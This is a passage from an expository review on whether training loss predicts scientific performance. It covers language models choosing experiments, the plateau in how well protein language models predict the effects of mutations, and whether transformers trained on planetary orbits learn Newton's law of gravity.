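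The researchers also examined how the models revised their beliefs. The direction of a rational forecaster's revisions should be unpredictable, because anyone who expects to become more optimistic tomorrow should be more optimistic today. The models' revisions were predictable, because the models overreacted to new data, especially the first batch, and their later revisions tended to go against their existing leanings.

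The models also mostly picked candidates similar to those already tried and listed in the prompt, even though they mentioned exploring in 92% of their written reasoning. Removing the history of past experiments from the prompt restored exploration. In one chemical reaction, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 also consistently avoided the best ligand (a molecule that binds to the metal in a catalyst).

This complicates the use of shuffled results as a test. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) proposes an automated laboratory run by AI agents, in which an agent passes only if its choices change when the results are shuffled. A model that overreacts to every result would pass easily. To show useful learning, an agent must also find more hits with the true results than with shuffled ones, and preferably more than a statistical method finds with the same budget.

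### From replayed data to working laboratories

All of these comparisons used recorded or simulated results, which makes hundreds of runs affordable. Wainrib and colleagues paid about $1.50 in model fees for a search that would have required 1,000 gene knockouts in a laboratory. But they warn that real measurements are noisier and vary from batch to batch, which could make feedback less useful.

Testing models on recorded experiments may also exaggerate their prior knowledge, because they could have been trained on the papers that reported those experiments. The 20 screens that Edwards and colleagues used are newer than the ones they trained their own system on, but at least some date from 2022, well before the language models were released. A model that had memorized a published hit would score well without being given any results, so giving it the true results would improve its score less.

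Reports from working laboratories avoid the problem of memorized answers when the experiments are new. Akke and colleagues cite successes in designing proteins and alloys and in studying how molecules break down. Scripps AI Enablement's *LEAP* describes a 2026 project at Renmin University of China that looks for additives to improve perovskite solar cells. The project is unrelated to LEAPBench. A language model specialized in the field helps search the literature and describe candidates, and Bayesian optimization helps rank them. Experts decide which candidates are feasible before anyone tests them.

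With this division of labor, a better solar cell would reflect the work of the whole team, so its efficiency alone would not show how much the language model contributed. Measuring that contribution would require repeating the search without the model, with the same experts and the same number of experiments. This comparison would still measure the value of one finished system, not the effect of its base model's loss.

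### Pretraining, post-training or tools

The clearest evidence about what improves these systems comes from training done after pretraining. Edwards and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on GLM-5.1's choices in earlier screens, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for finding hits. Its score rose from 2.65 to 3.69. Part of the improvement may have come from following instructions better, since the share of unusable picks fell from 23% to 17%. Pareto reports that reinforcement learning also made Llama 3.1 8B more efficient on 14 of 21 LEAPBench tasks it had not been trained on, although chance alone would produce at least 14 improvements about 9% of the time.

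Tools produced some of the largest gains, but mainly when they chose the experiments in place of the language model. Akke and colleagues let language models consult the statistical methods they were being compared with, which did not reliably help. Edwards and colleagues instead had a language model choose the first three batches, then used a small neural network trained on 1,349 earlier screens to choose the rest. With Gemini 3.1 Pro making the early choices, the combination scored 5.67, compared with 4.71 for Gemini alone and 4.83 for the network alone. The network has only about 4.4 million parameters. Training it on more past screens improved its performance, but making it larger hardly helped.

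*Practical Bayesian Optimization for Scientific Discovery* (2026) also uses a statistical method to choose experiments, and uses large pretrained models only to describe the candidates. It reports better results on 61 benchmarks than either ordinary Gaussian processes or language models that choose experiments based on the results in their prompts.

The evidence that pretraining helps is more indirect. When models saw no experimental results, scores varied widely among those Edwards and colleagues tested, and they note that larger language models did better on an earlier version of the benchmark without feedback. Both findings are consistent with lower loss leading to better first guesses. But none of these studies measured base-model loss or varied it while keeping post-training the same, so they do not isolate its effect on choosing experiments. Researchers could start with open models,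 whose loss they can calculate, and check whether loss predicts the score without results, the improvement from seeing results, or both.

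## Protein language models and the effects of mutations

Unlike the studies of gene and molecule searches, research on protein language models has measured both loss and success at a laboratory task for the same models. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, with a different letter for each of the 20 standard kinds. A model can learn to predict those letters much as a text model learns to predict words.

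*Evolutionary-scale prediction of atomic-level protein structure with a language model* (Lin, Akin and colleagues, 2023) describes ESM-2, a family of six such models from Meta with 8 million to 15 billion parameters. During training, the researchers hid 15% of the amino acids in each sequence, and the model gave each of the 20 kinds of amino acid a probability of filling each gap. The loss works as it does for text, except that it covers only the hidden amino acids and the model can use the sequence on both sides of each gap.

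A model that guessed at random would have a perplexity of 20. On sequences kept out of training, the smallest ESM-2 model reached 10.45 and the largest 6.37, which correspond to losses of 2.35 and 1.85. The models learned only from sequences, without measurements of what the proteins do.

### Scoring a mutation

A mutation replaces one amino acid with another. To predict its effect, researchers hide that position, have the model assign probabilities to the 20 amino acids, and calculate

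score = ln p(new amino acid) − ln p(original amino acid).

A score near zero predicts little effect, and a very negative score predicts harm. The method relies on natural selection. Many mutations have already occurred during evolution and harmful ones tend to die out, so an amino acid that often appears in a particular setting probably works there.

Suppose the original amino acid at one position is leucine, and the model gives it a probability of 0.50. The last column shows each altered protein's activity in the laboratory, compared with that of the original protein.

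| Replacement | Probability | Score | Measured activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isoleucine | 0.25 | −0.69 | 80% |
| Valine | 0.10 | −1.61 | 90% |
| Alanine | 0.02 | −3.22 | 40% |
| Proline | 0.005 | −4.61 | 5% |

Scores and activities are in different units, so researchers compare only their order, using Spearman's rank correlation. If d is the difference between a mutation's two ranks and n is the number of mutations, the correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)). Here the model's ranking and the laboratory's differ only in the order of isoleucine and valine, so the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8.

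The probability of leucine doesn't affect this ranking, because all four scores subtract the same number. The original amino acid's probability matters a lot when researchers rank mutations from different positions together, because a model that assigns it a very high probability at one position will rate nearly every mutation there as harmful.

The laboratory measurements come from deep mutational scanning, in which biologists make hundreds or thousands of variants of a protein and test them all, for example by measuring how fast cells carrying each one grow. *ProteinGym*, by Notin, Kollasch and colleagues, gathers many of these experiments into what is now the standard benchmark. Its main part covers 217 experiments and about 2.5 million variants. The experiments measure a protein's activity, binding, stability or abundance, or the growth of the organism that carries it. Researchers in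 the field call all of these "fitness".

### Better structures, but not better mutation scores

Loss closely tracked how well ESM-2 models could predict a protein's three-dimensional shape. Lin and colleagues trained an additional network to turn the models' internal activity into coordinates for each atom, then compared the results with known structures. Across the models, perplexity correlated with accuracy at −0.99 on one set of proteins and −1.00 on another. Such high correlations are easier to get with a few models of similar design, but the link also appeared in individual proteins. For one protein, perplexity fell from 11.3 to 6.8 between the 35-million and 150-million-parameter models, and the typical error in atoms' positions fell from 7.0 to 3.2 angstroms.

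Mutation scores showed a different trend. The table gives average rank correlations from *A General Harness for Protein Foundation Model Fitness Prediction* (Tan, Tian and colleagues, 2026). VenusMutHub contains 905 smaller sets of biochemical measurements, and VenusViroHub covers viral proteins.

| ESM-2 parameters | ProteinGym | VenusMutHub | VenusViroHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.223 | 0.079 | 0.015 |
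| 35 million | 0.321 | 0.122 | 0.026 |
| 150 million | 0.388 | 0.167 | 0.071 |
| 650 million | 0.415 | 0.169 | 0.111 |
| 3 billion | 0.407 | 0.182 | 0.145 |

On ProteinGym, the correlation rose by 0.192 between the smallest model and the 650-million-parameter one, then fell by 0.008, which is too small a drop to mean much by itself. But Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* that the 15-billion-parameter model did worse than the next two sizes down, although it had the lowest loss. The same happened in two other families. The 3-billion-parameter version of xTrimoPGLM beat the 10-billion and 100-billion versions, and the 1-billion and 3-billion versions of ProGen3 beat the 10-billion and 46-billion versions.

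Pascal Notin, who led the work on ProteinGym, asked in a 2025 essay whether protein language models had hit a "scaling wall". Notin found that their accuracy leveled off after about a billion parameters and declined after about five billion. *Efficient inference, training, and fine-tuning of protein language models* also reports that ESM-2's accuracy peaked at 650 million parameters on data from 94 human proteins. *Fitness Landscape for Antibodies 2* reports that larger models were no better at predicting the binding or clumping of antibody drugs, and only marginally better at predicting their stability in heat.

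*RITA* (2022) reported that scores rose with model size across all four of its models, on the 94 experiments then in ProteinGym. But on the current 217 experiments, Tan and colleagues report almost equal scores for the two largest RITA models, 0.309 and 0.305.

The virus results show that the plateau depends on the protein. On VenusViroHub, each larger ESM-2 model did better, with no sign that the gains had ended at 3 billion parameters. On *ViroGym* (2026), another virus benchmark, the 15-billion-parameter ESM-2 model also scored highest, but the rise was uneven and small, from 0.139 for the smallest model to 0.173. VenusMutHub is harder to interpret because the 3-billion-parameter model did best when the researchers hid each position before scoring it, as in the table, but the 150-million-parameter model did best when they left the sequence complete.

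### What happens when a model is too confident

Hou and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing each model's loss on a natural protein with its accuracy on that protein's mutations, using 154 of the ProteinGym experiments. Accuracy was highest when the loss was about 1.2, meaning the model gave the original amino acids a probability of about 30% on average, and was lower when the loss was higher or lower than that. Models with quite different designs were most accurate at a similar loss, and within the best range all sizes of ESM-2 did about equally well. The 650-million-parameter model did best overall because its loss fell in that range for more proteins.

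A model at either extreme cannot rank mutations because it gives them all the same score. That score is zero if the model gives all 20 amino acids equal probability, and infinitely bad if it gives every original amino acid a probability of 1.

On PTEN, a human protein that suppresses tumors, the smallest ESM-2 model scored most mutations near zero. The largest scored most of them as very harmful, because it gave nearly every original amino acid a probability close to 1. In the laboratory, about 20% of PTEN mutations were harmful, and both models' scores had correlations below 0.3 with the measurements. The 150-million-parameter model separated harmful mutations from harmless ones much better, with correlations of 0.55 for cell growth and 0.46 for stability.

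This analysis measures loss on ProteinGym's proteins, whereas developers report held-out loss. ProteinGym's proteins are mostly well studied, and many have close relatives in the training data, so a very low loss on one of them may partly reflect memorization. Held-out loss kept improving up to 15 billion parameters, so a developer who tracked only that loss would not have known that mutation scores were getting worse.

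Viral proteins fit this explanation. They are scarce in the databases, so ESM-2's loss on them is still high, and increasing the model's size lowers it toward the best range instead of past it.

Hou and colleagues found that models got worse at telling which positions are sensitive when their loss became very low. The models' ability to tell which replacements are worst at a given position kept improving as they gave the original amino acid a higher probability, but it remained weak, and no ProteinGym model averaged a correlation above 0.3 on it. This makes sense because the original amino acid's probability affects the score's comparisons between positions but cancels out of comparisons at the same position.

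### Ancestry and uneven sampling

Memorization is a flaw in particular models, and better training might remove it. A more basic problem is that even a model that perfectly predicts the sequence databases could predict the effects of mutations poorly. Species share amino acids partly because those amino acids help the protein function, but also because the species inherited them from a common ancestor. Biologists have also sequenced some species far more than others.

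Suppose alanine and serine work equally well at one position of a protein. All mammals inherited alanine there, all bacteria inherited serine, and 90% of the sequences in the database come from mammals. At a second position, replacing glycine with tryptophan damages the protein, but 1% of the sequences in each group have tryptophan. Two models score the alanine-to-serine and glycine-to-tryptophan mutations in a mammal's protein. One model can't distinguish the groups, while the other infers the group from the rest of the sequence and gives alanine a probability of 99.9% at the first position.

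| | Cannot tell the groups apart | Infers the group |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at the first position | 0.33 | 0.001 |
| Score of alanine to serine (harmless) | −2.2 | −6.9 |
| Score of glycine to tryptophan (harmful) | −4.6 | −4.6 |

The second model predicts the database much better but ranks the two mutations in the wrong order. Training it on more sequences of the same kind would only raise the probability it assigns to alanine in mammals. The first model ranks the mutations correctly because it is too simple to represent the family tree.

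In 2022, Weinstein and colleagues attributed the weaker results of larger protein models to better density estimation, or a closer fit to the distribution of sequences in the data. Their argument directly challenges the use of loss to predict performance, because it implies that improving the loss can itself make performance worse.

In 2024, Ding and Steinhardt measured how much a protein's species affects the probability that a model gives to the whole protein. According to Valence Labs' *Protein language models are biased by unequal sequence sampling*, species explained between 26% and 69% of the variation in these probabilities, after accounting for the type of protein. The bias seems to follow the makeup of the databases, where standard laboratory organisms are overrepresented. Designing a protein by raising its probability under such a model may therefore make it more like the proteins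 of well-studied species. This is a particular problem for proteins from extremophiles, organisms adapted to conditions such as great heat, because the model can give low probabilities to the unusual features that help them survive.

Hou and colleagues doubt that better density estimation is the whole explanation. If it were, a large model's loss on a protein should reflect how much that protein's sequence varies among its relatives, and for ESM-2 it mostly didn't. The random starting point of training also had a surprisingly large effect on loss. Five models with the same design and training data but different starting points differed in loss by more than 0.5 on about 10% of proteins, and on one protein two of them had losses of 1.1 and 2.3.

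Whether the model was confident at the right positions mattered more than its loss. In the 2025 version of the study, Hou and colleagues compared ESM-2 with EVE, which is trained separately for each protein on that protein's relatives. The largest ESM-2 model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.47 with laboratory measurements for proteins where it agreed well with EVE about which positions evolution had conserved, and 0.23 where the two agreed poorly. Among proteins on which the large model had a very low loss, the correlation still averaged 0.43 for the eight where it agreed well with EVE, so a very low loss isn't always harmful.

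This evidence doesn't refute Weinstein and colleagues, because EVE gives less weight to near-duplicate sequences. Even if a model fit the raw database perfectly, its predictions would still differ from EVE's. Both explanations are probably partly right. Ancestry and sampling limit what any model can learn about fitness from the databases, while memorization and chance add errors that vary from model to model.

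### Adding relatives and structure

One response is to give the model information about the particular protein. Biologists can line up a protein's relatives in a multiple sequence alignment, which shows which amino acid each species has at each position. Simply counting the amino acids at each position works fairly well. On their subset of ProteinGym, Hou and colleagues got a correlation of 0.36 from such counts and 0.41 from EVE, so methods that learn from one family at a time are competitive with models trained on millions of proteins.

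Tan and colleagues combined existing models with alignments and predicted structures. Their software mixes each model's scores with the counts from the alignment and reduces the model's general preference for common amino acids. It also predicts smaller effects where the structure is uncertain and on the protein's surface, where mutations usually do less damage. In the table, ESM3 is a successor to ESM-2 that also learned from structures, and ProSST is a small model that takes the protein's structure as input.

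| Model | ProteinGym score alone | With added information |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 8 million parameters | 0.223 | 0.395 |
| ESM-2, 650 million | 0.415 | 0.470 |
| ESM-2, 3 billion | 0.407 | 0.462 |
| ESM3 | 0.442 | 0.483 |
| ProSST, best single version | 0.507 | 0.541 |
| Six versions of ProSST combined | 0.524 | 0.556 |

The best single version of ProSST scored 0.507 alone, and another version reached 0.541 with the added information. The software improved all 71 setups that the team tried without changing any model's weights or loss. With the software, the smallest ESM-2 model nearly matched the 3-billion-parameter model without it. The models' losses alone would not have predicted this gain or the success of ProSST, which has about 110 million parameters.

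### Better data, larger models and fine-tuning

If the databases are the problem, better data might restore the benefit of scale. The 2024 preprint *Protein Language Models* points out that scaling up assumes the databases represent fitness accurately. Simply adding sequences has not reliably helped. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (2025) compares models trained on yearly snapshots of a protein database from 2011 to 2024 and finds that accuracy did not rise steadily as the database grew.

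Another approach separates fitness from other causes of change. Some mutations are common in antibodies because the process that alters antibody genes produces them often, whether or not they help. *Separating selection from mutation in antibody language models* describes a model that accounts for this process separately and learns only which changes survive. It predicted the measured effects of mutations better than the general protein models ESM-2 and ProGen2. An ordinary loss can't be calculated from the model's output, because the model estimates how strongly selection favors each change, not how probable each sequence is.

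Newer general models have so far brought modest gains at most. ESM3 scored 0.442, higher than any ESM-2 model, but its additional training on structures may explain the gain. ESM C, which was trained only on sequences, scored 0.409 with 300 million parameters and 0.407 with 600 million. Evo 2 was trained on DNA instead of proteins. Arcadia Science reports that it has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters from about 40,000 genomes. Notin's essay placed it near the bottom of the ProteinGym rankings. This is a narrow test of Evo 2, because proteins are only part of what a DNA model has to predict. Still, its huge training set did not remove the problem of shared ancestry, which Arcadia Science traces to the biologist Joseph Felsenstein's 1985 work on comparisons among small numbers of species.

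Fine-tuning on laboratory measurements has the largest effect on how model size relates to fitness prediction. Hou and colleagues note that larger ProGen3 models tended to predict fitness better than smaller ones after this training, although the largest had done worse before it. *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins* describes these models, which have up to 46 billion parameters and were trained on 1.5 trillion amino acids. The large models had apparently learned useful information that their raw probabilities did not reveal. Structure prediction may have kept improving for a similar reason, since it also relied on an additional network trained on laboratory results.

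*PFMBench* (2025) reports that models' ProteinGym scores before fine-tuning do not correlate with their results after it. The plateau may therefore reflect one way of using these models more than what they have learned. But even with fine-tuning, scale does not always help. In *Feature Reuse and Scaling*, Li, Amini and colleagues ran 370 experiments that reused pretrained models for new tasks, and on many of those tasks larger models or longer pretraining did not improve results.

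### How far the comparison with text models goes

ProteinGym shows that as loss falls steadily, the same models can improve steadily on one scientific task and not at all on another. That alone is a reason not to treat loss as a general predictor of performance. It is much less clear whether text models will reach a similar plateau.

ESM-2 trains on protein sequences without any information about how well each protein works, whereas text models train on papers and textbooks that report measurements and explain them. A text model can therefore lower its loss by predicting the results of mutation experiments, while ESM-2 can only predict sequences that evolution has preserved. Text also has a sampling problem, because how often authors repeat a claim depends on fashion as well as truth. But it includes criticism of popular claims, which a model can learn from.

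ESM-2 also had little training data for its size, about 65 million different sequences. If each had around 300 amino acids, that is only about 1.3 amino acids per parameter for the largest model. Developers usually train text models on many more tokens per parameter. Hou and colleagues suggest that this ratio affects whether a model memorizes its data or learns general patterns. Text models may therefore be less prone to the overconfidence that spoiled the scores for PTEN.

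The way researchers use the models matters too. A mutation score is calculated directly from the model's probabilities, so the ranking of mutations gets worse if the model is nearly certain about an amino acid when it shouldn't be. BrainBench used text models in a similar way, but most scientific work with text models relies on answers that the models write after post-training, which is closer to using a fine-tuned protein model.

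Hou and colleagues mention a parallel in text. In a 2020 study, people gave the highest quality ratings to sentences to which a language model assigned moderate probability, and lower ratings to the most probable ones. But that study compared sentences rather than models with different losses. A mismatch between training and test data can also reverse the usual link between loss and accuracy in text models, as it did for the small model tested on long strings of digits. Nobody has shown, though, that lower loss makes large text models worse at science.

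Researchers could see the plateau in protein models because laboratories had already measured the effects of millions of mutations. There is no comparable record of which experiments proposed by text models turned out to be informative, so a similar plateau in experimental design could go unnoticed for some time.

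## Predicting planetary orbits and learning the law of gravity

Protein models learn from databases shaped by ancestry and uneven sampling, so their failures may come from the data. Planetary orbits are a cleaner test because researchers can simulate millions of them and know which law produced them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated orbits to test whether a model that learns to predict planets' positions also learns the law of gravity. The loss here comes from a model trained on orbits, not text.

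### What Newton's law adds to Kepler's rules

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found three rules in observations of the planets. Each planet moves on an ellipse with the sun at one focus. The line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its orbit's size, so a planet four times as far out as Earth takes eight years to orbit the sun (4³ = 8²).

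Isaac Newton's law, published in 1687, gives the force between any two masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r:

F = G m₁m₂/r², where G is a constant.

Kepler's ellipses follow from Newton's laws of gravity and motion. *Constructive Euclidean Proofs of the Equivalence Between Keplerian Orbits and Newton's Inverse-Square* (2026) explains that a body under an inverse-square force can also follow a parabola or a hyperbola, depending on its initial position and velocity.

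The law also relates the Moon's orbit to the fall of a stone. The Moon is about 60 times as far from Earth's center as the stone is, so Earth should accelerate it 1/60², or 1/3,600, as much. The stone accelerates at 9.8 meters per second squared, so the Moon should accelerate at about 0.0027 meters per second squared, which matches the acceleration that keeps it in orbit. Kepler's rules don't relate these two accelerations.

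| Situation | Kepler's rules | Newton's law |
|---|---|---|
| Mars's position next month | Correct | Correct |
| A comet too fast to return | Not covered | Follows a hyperbola |
| A stone thrown on Earth | Not covered | After one second, 4.9 meters below a straight path |
| Planets that noticeably pull on each other | Errors build up | Correct |

Kepler's rules and Newton's law make different predictions about planets only in the last row, where the planets affect each other. *Nii-body* (2026) shows that adding up separate Keplerian orbits can cause large long-term errors in such systems. If the planets don't affect each other, a model that uses Kepler's rules and one that uses Newton's law predict the same positions and have the same loss, however much data there is. Solomonoff's preference for short explanations may not distinguish between them either, because Kepler's rules are also a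 short description of those orbits.

### Ten million solar systems

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets and a star between half and five times as heavy as the sun. They recorded positions every week in half of the systems and every six months in the rest. To turn positions into tokens, they divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometers wide. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next token.

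On new solar systems, the model's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the planet's last position when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting a hundred steps ahead.

However, the team left out the weak pull between planets and calculated each path with Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at any time. A model could therefore reach the lowest possible loss using only Kepler's rules, without learning the law of gravity.

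### How the inductive-bias probe works

Vafa and colleagues could not tell from predictive accuracy which rules the model used, so they looked at how it learned new tasks. A few examples usually fit many rules, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some of those rules over others. Someone who understood Newton's mechanics would generalize from the planets' masses, positions and velocities, which make up the state of the system.

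The method is easiest to follow in a simpler case, which Vafa describes in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025). A frog on a row of lily pads calls out "right", "left" or "stay" as it moves, and a model learns to predict the next call. If the frog starts on the first pad, "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both take it to the second. The probe checks whether the model treats the two sequences alike:

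1. Give each pad a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model, meaning train it further, on 100 sequences labeled by the pad where the frog ends up.
3. Record the labels it predicts for new sequences.
4. Repeat this with 100 sets of labels, starting from the original model each time.
5. Measure how consistently sequences ending on the same pad get the same prediction, and sequences ending on different pads get different ones.

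For orbits, the labels were weighted sums of the masses, positions and velocities. The researchers compared the model with an "oracle", a simple learner given the true state. The model often made different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state and similar predictions for orbits in very different states.

### Five formulas for gravity

In a more direct test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model to output the force on a planet. They gave it 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They applied symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that reproduces a set of numbers, separately to five samples of its predictions, which they called galaxies.

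| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas leave out distance, and none includes both masses. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples, so the search could find the law when the predictions followed it.

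Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. But the samples were all drawn at random from one fine-tuned model's predictions on the same test set. More likely, no short formula fits those predictions, so the search returned whichever formula happened to come closest on each sample.

The comparison with the oracle was also somewhat unfair. A planet's path around a much heavier star hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so no model could infer that mass from the positions, but the oracle was given it. The team partly allowed for this by revealing two true forces from each test system, which is enough to determine how the unknown masses affect the force. For our solar system, they also rescaled the forces to remove the effect of mass. They then trained another model on 10 million pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses do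 affect the motion. The search still found an incorrect law, F ∝ m₁/e^r, so missing information about mass doesn't seem to explain the failure.

### Legal moves without the whole board

The networks did better in the frog experiments with few pads than with many. With five pads, all five kinds of network always predicted a legal move, but their probe scores differed. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same pad alike and 0.68 for telling pads apart. An LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

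Vafa and colleagues also tested models that had learned to predict moves in Othello, a board game played with black and white discs. The transformer's top prediction was legal 99.9% of the time, yet it scored only 0.70 and 0.62 on the probe. When they fine-tuned a model to output the whole board, it often got discs wrong, but the board it produced still had the right set of legal next moves. This result is unsurprising, because low loss requires a model to distinguish two boards only if they lead to different predictions.

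Learning to predict moves still taught the transformer a lot about the board. After fine-tuning to judge which player had more discs, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a transformer without the earlier training. Vafa and colleagues report that models with better probe scores did better on such tasks, but their tables don't clearly support this. They combine the two probe scores by dividing the first by one minus the second. By that measure, the simplest network ranked first of five on Othello, but it was the least accurate on all three new tasks.

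The team also tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three general language models from 2025. For each of five solar systems, they gave the model 450 positions of a planet and the true force at ten of them, and asked for the other values without saying that they were forces. Most predictions were poor. According to an earlier version of *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, the search found a force proportional to m₁ for o3 and Gemini, and to 1/(m₂ − 0.50) for Claude. With only five systems, though, mass alone is enough to distinguish them, so the absence of distance from these formulas proves little. These models are also old, and newer ones have recovered hidden formulas in simulated worlds when they could run experiments.

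### A model that represents forces

The failure might be due to the orbit model's small size or to details of its design. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute it to the division of coordinates into bins. At the start of training, a transformer has no information about which bins are next to each other. Even after training, a weighted sum of the numbers representing each bin in Vafa and colleagues' model matched the bin's true coordinate only roughly, with an R² of 0.86. Without accurate positions, a model can't calculate the distances it needs to compute 1/r².

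In small experiments with simple waves, Liu and colleagues found that the error in this map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^(1.33),

where D is the number of training tokens and V the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Using more than about eight numbers to represent each bin hardly helped. In the lay summary of *From Kepler to Newton*, the team argues that the solution is a few simple assumptions about the physical world, not more data or a larger model. But these experiments used networks with only two layers. The original model must also have had accurate positions in some form to predict orbits so well, and Liu and colleagues accept that it could have stored them in a way their test would miss.

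They next built a model that received coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that it learned to correct small errors. What it learned then depended on how many earlier positions it could use. Newton's mechanics needs only two, because

next position ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)².

Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1, in units where the star's pull gives it an acceleration of 1/r². It is now at (1, 0), and 0.2 time units ago it was at (0.980, −0.199). Its acceleration is (−1, 0), so the formula gives its position 0.2 time units from now as (2 − 0.980 − 0.04, 0.199), or (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimals. Kepler's method would instead fit an ellipse through many earlier positions and continue along it.

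The table shows how well a weighted sum of the model's internal activity matched the force and the measurements of the ellipse.

| Positions available | Force (R²) | Ellipse (R²) | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | Higher |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | Lower |

The model with the better representation of the force made worse predictions. Noise in two positions can distort its forecast, while an ellipse fitted to a hundred positions is less sensitive to noise. A developer who chose between the models by prediction error would have picked the one that fits an ellipse, as Kepler did.

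It is less certain that the other model learned Newton's law. Liu and colleagues gave every star the same mass, while Vafa and colleagues varied the mass, which can't be worked out from two positions. The high R² for force may also be partly automatic, because acceleration in the formula above is nearly a weighted sum of three successive positions. A model that holds two of them and predicts the third well already contains most of what the test measures.

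A model can also contain information that doesn't affect its predictions. In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) found this in a network that predicted a pendulum's motion. They could read the pendulum's energy almost perfectly from the network's activity, but replacing it with the energy of a different swing left the next prediction essentially unchanged. The same replacement had a strong effect when they trained an output to give the height of the swing. Force is more likely than energy to matter for the next position, since it appears in the formula. Still, Liu and colleagues only speculate that such a model would cope better with unfamiliar situations.

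### Broader data and other training methods

Even if narrow data can't distinguish Kepler's method from Newton's, more varied data might. Liu argues in the blog post *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* that several theories can work equally well when the only task is predicting the motion of planets. But a purely geometric method would fail on chaotic motion, so a model would need something like Newton's mechanics to keep its loss low.

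Several experiments support parts of this argument. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) reports that transformers trained on a single task about the locations of cities formed quite different internal maps, and that training on several tasks made the maps more alike. In *FoLaSim* (2026), varying the physical law in the training data made models' predictions more sensitive to it. Four existing video models did not adjust to a changed law and instead relied on examples that looked like the case they had to predict.

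The closest parallel to the orbit results is *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026), which tested video models that had learned only to predict images. After seeing two seconds of motion, five of six models with broad earlier training reproduced all three levels of physical behavior in the test, including an effect that barely appeared in the training data. Two models trained from scratch fit the data more closely but failed on new poses and scenes that the others could handle, so here too a closer fit did not mean better generalization.

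General language models have an advantage over all of these systems because Newton's law often appears in their training text. That advantage is smaller for a law that nobody has written down. To learn such a law, a model would depend more on data for which the competing explanations predict different results.

Another option is to change the training objective. Teoh, Tomar and Ahn (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, point out that ordinary next-token training does not specifically train a model to summarize the past in a compact state. They also trained models to predict their own next internal state, which improved results in planning, reasoning and language tasks.

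Researchers can also build physics into the model, but only physics they already know. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026), adding a mechanics component to a video predictor cut its average error on a pendulum's angle from 0.88 to 0.22 radians over 400 steps, though both versions were trained only to predict one step ahead. Vafa and colleagues note that an earlier team recovered Newton's law of gravity from orbital data using a network with Newton's laws of motion built in.

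Some tasks don't require an accurate model of the physics. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, studied agents that control simple simulated devices, such as a cart balancing a pole. Some agents earned high rewards even though their internal forecasts were poor, because other parts of the system compensated for the errors. In one agent trained on 30 tasks, forecast accuracy and reward were essentially uncorrelated across the tasks.
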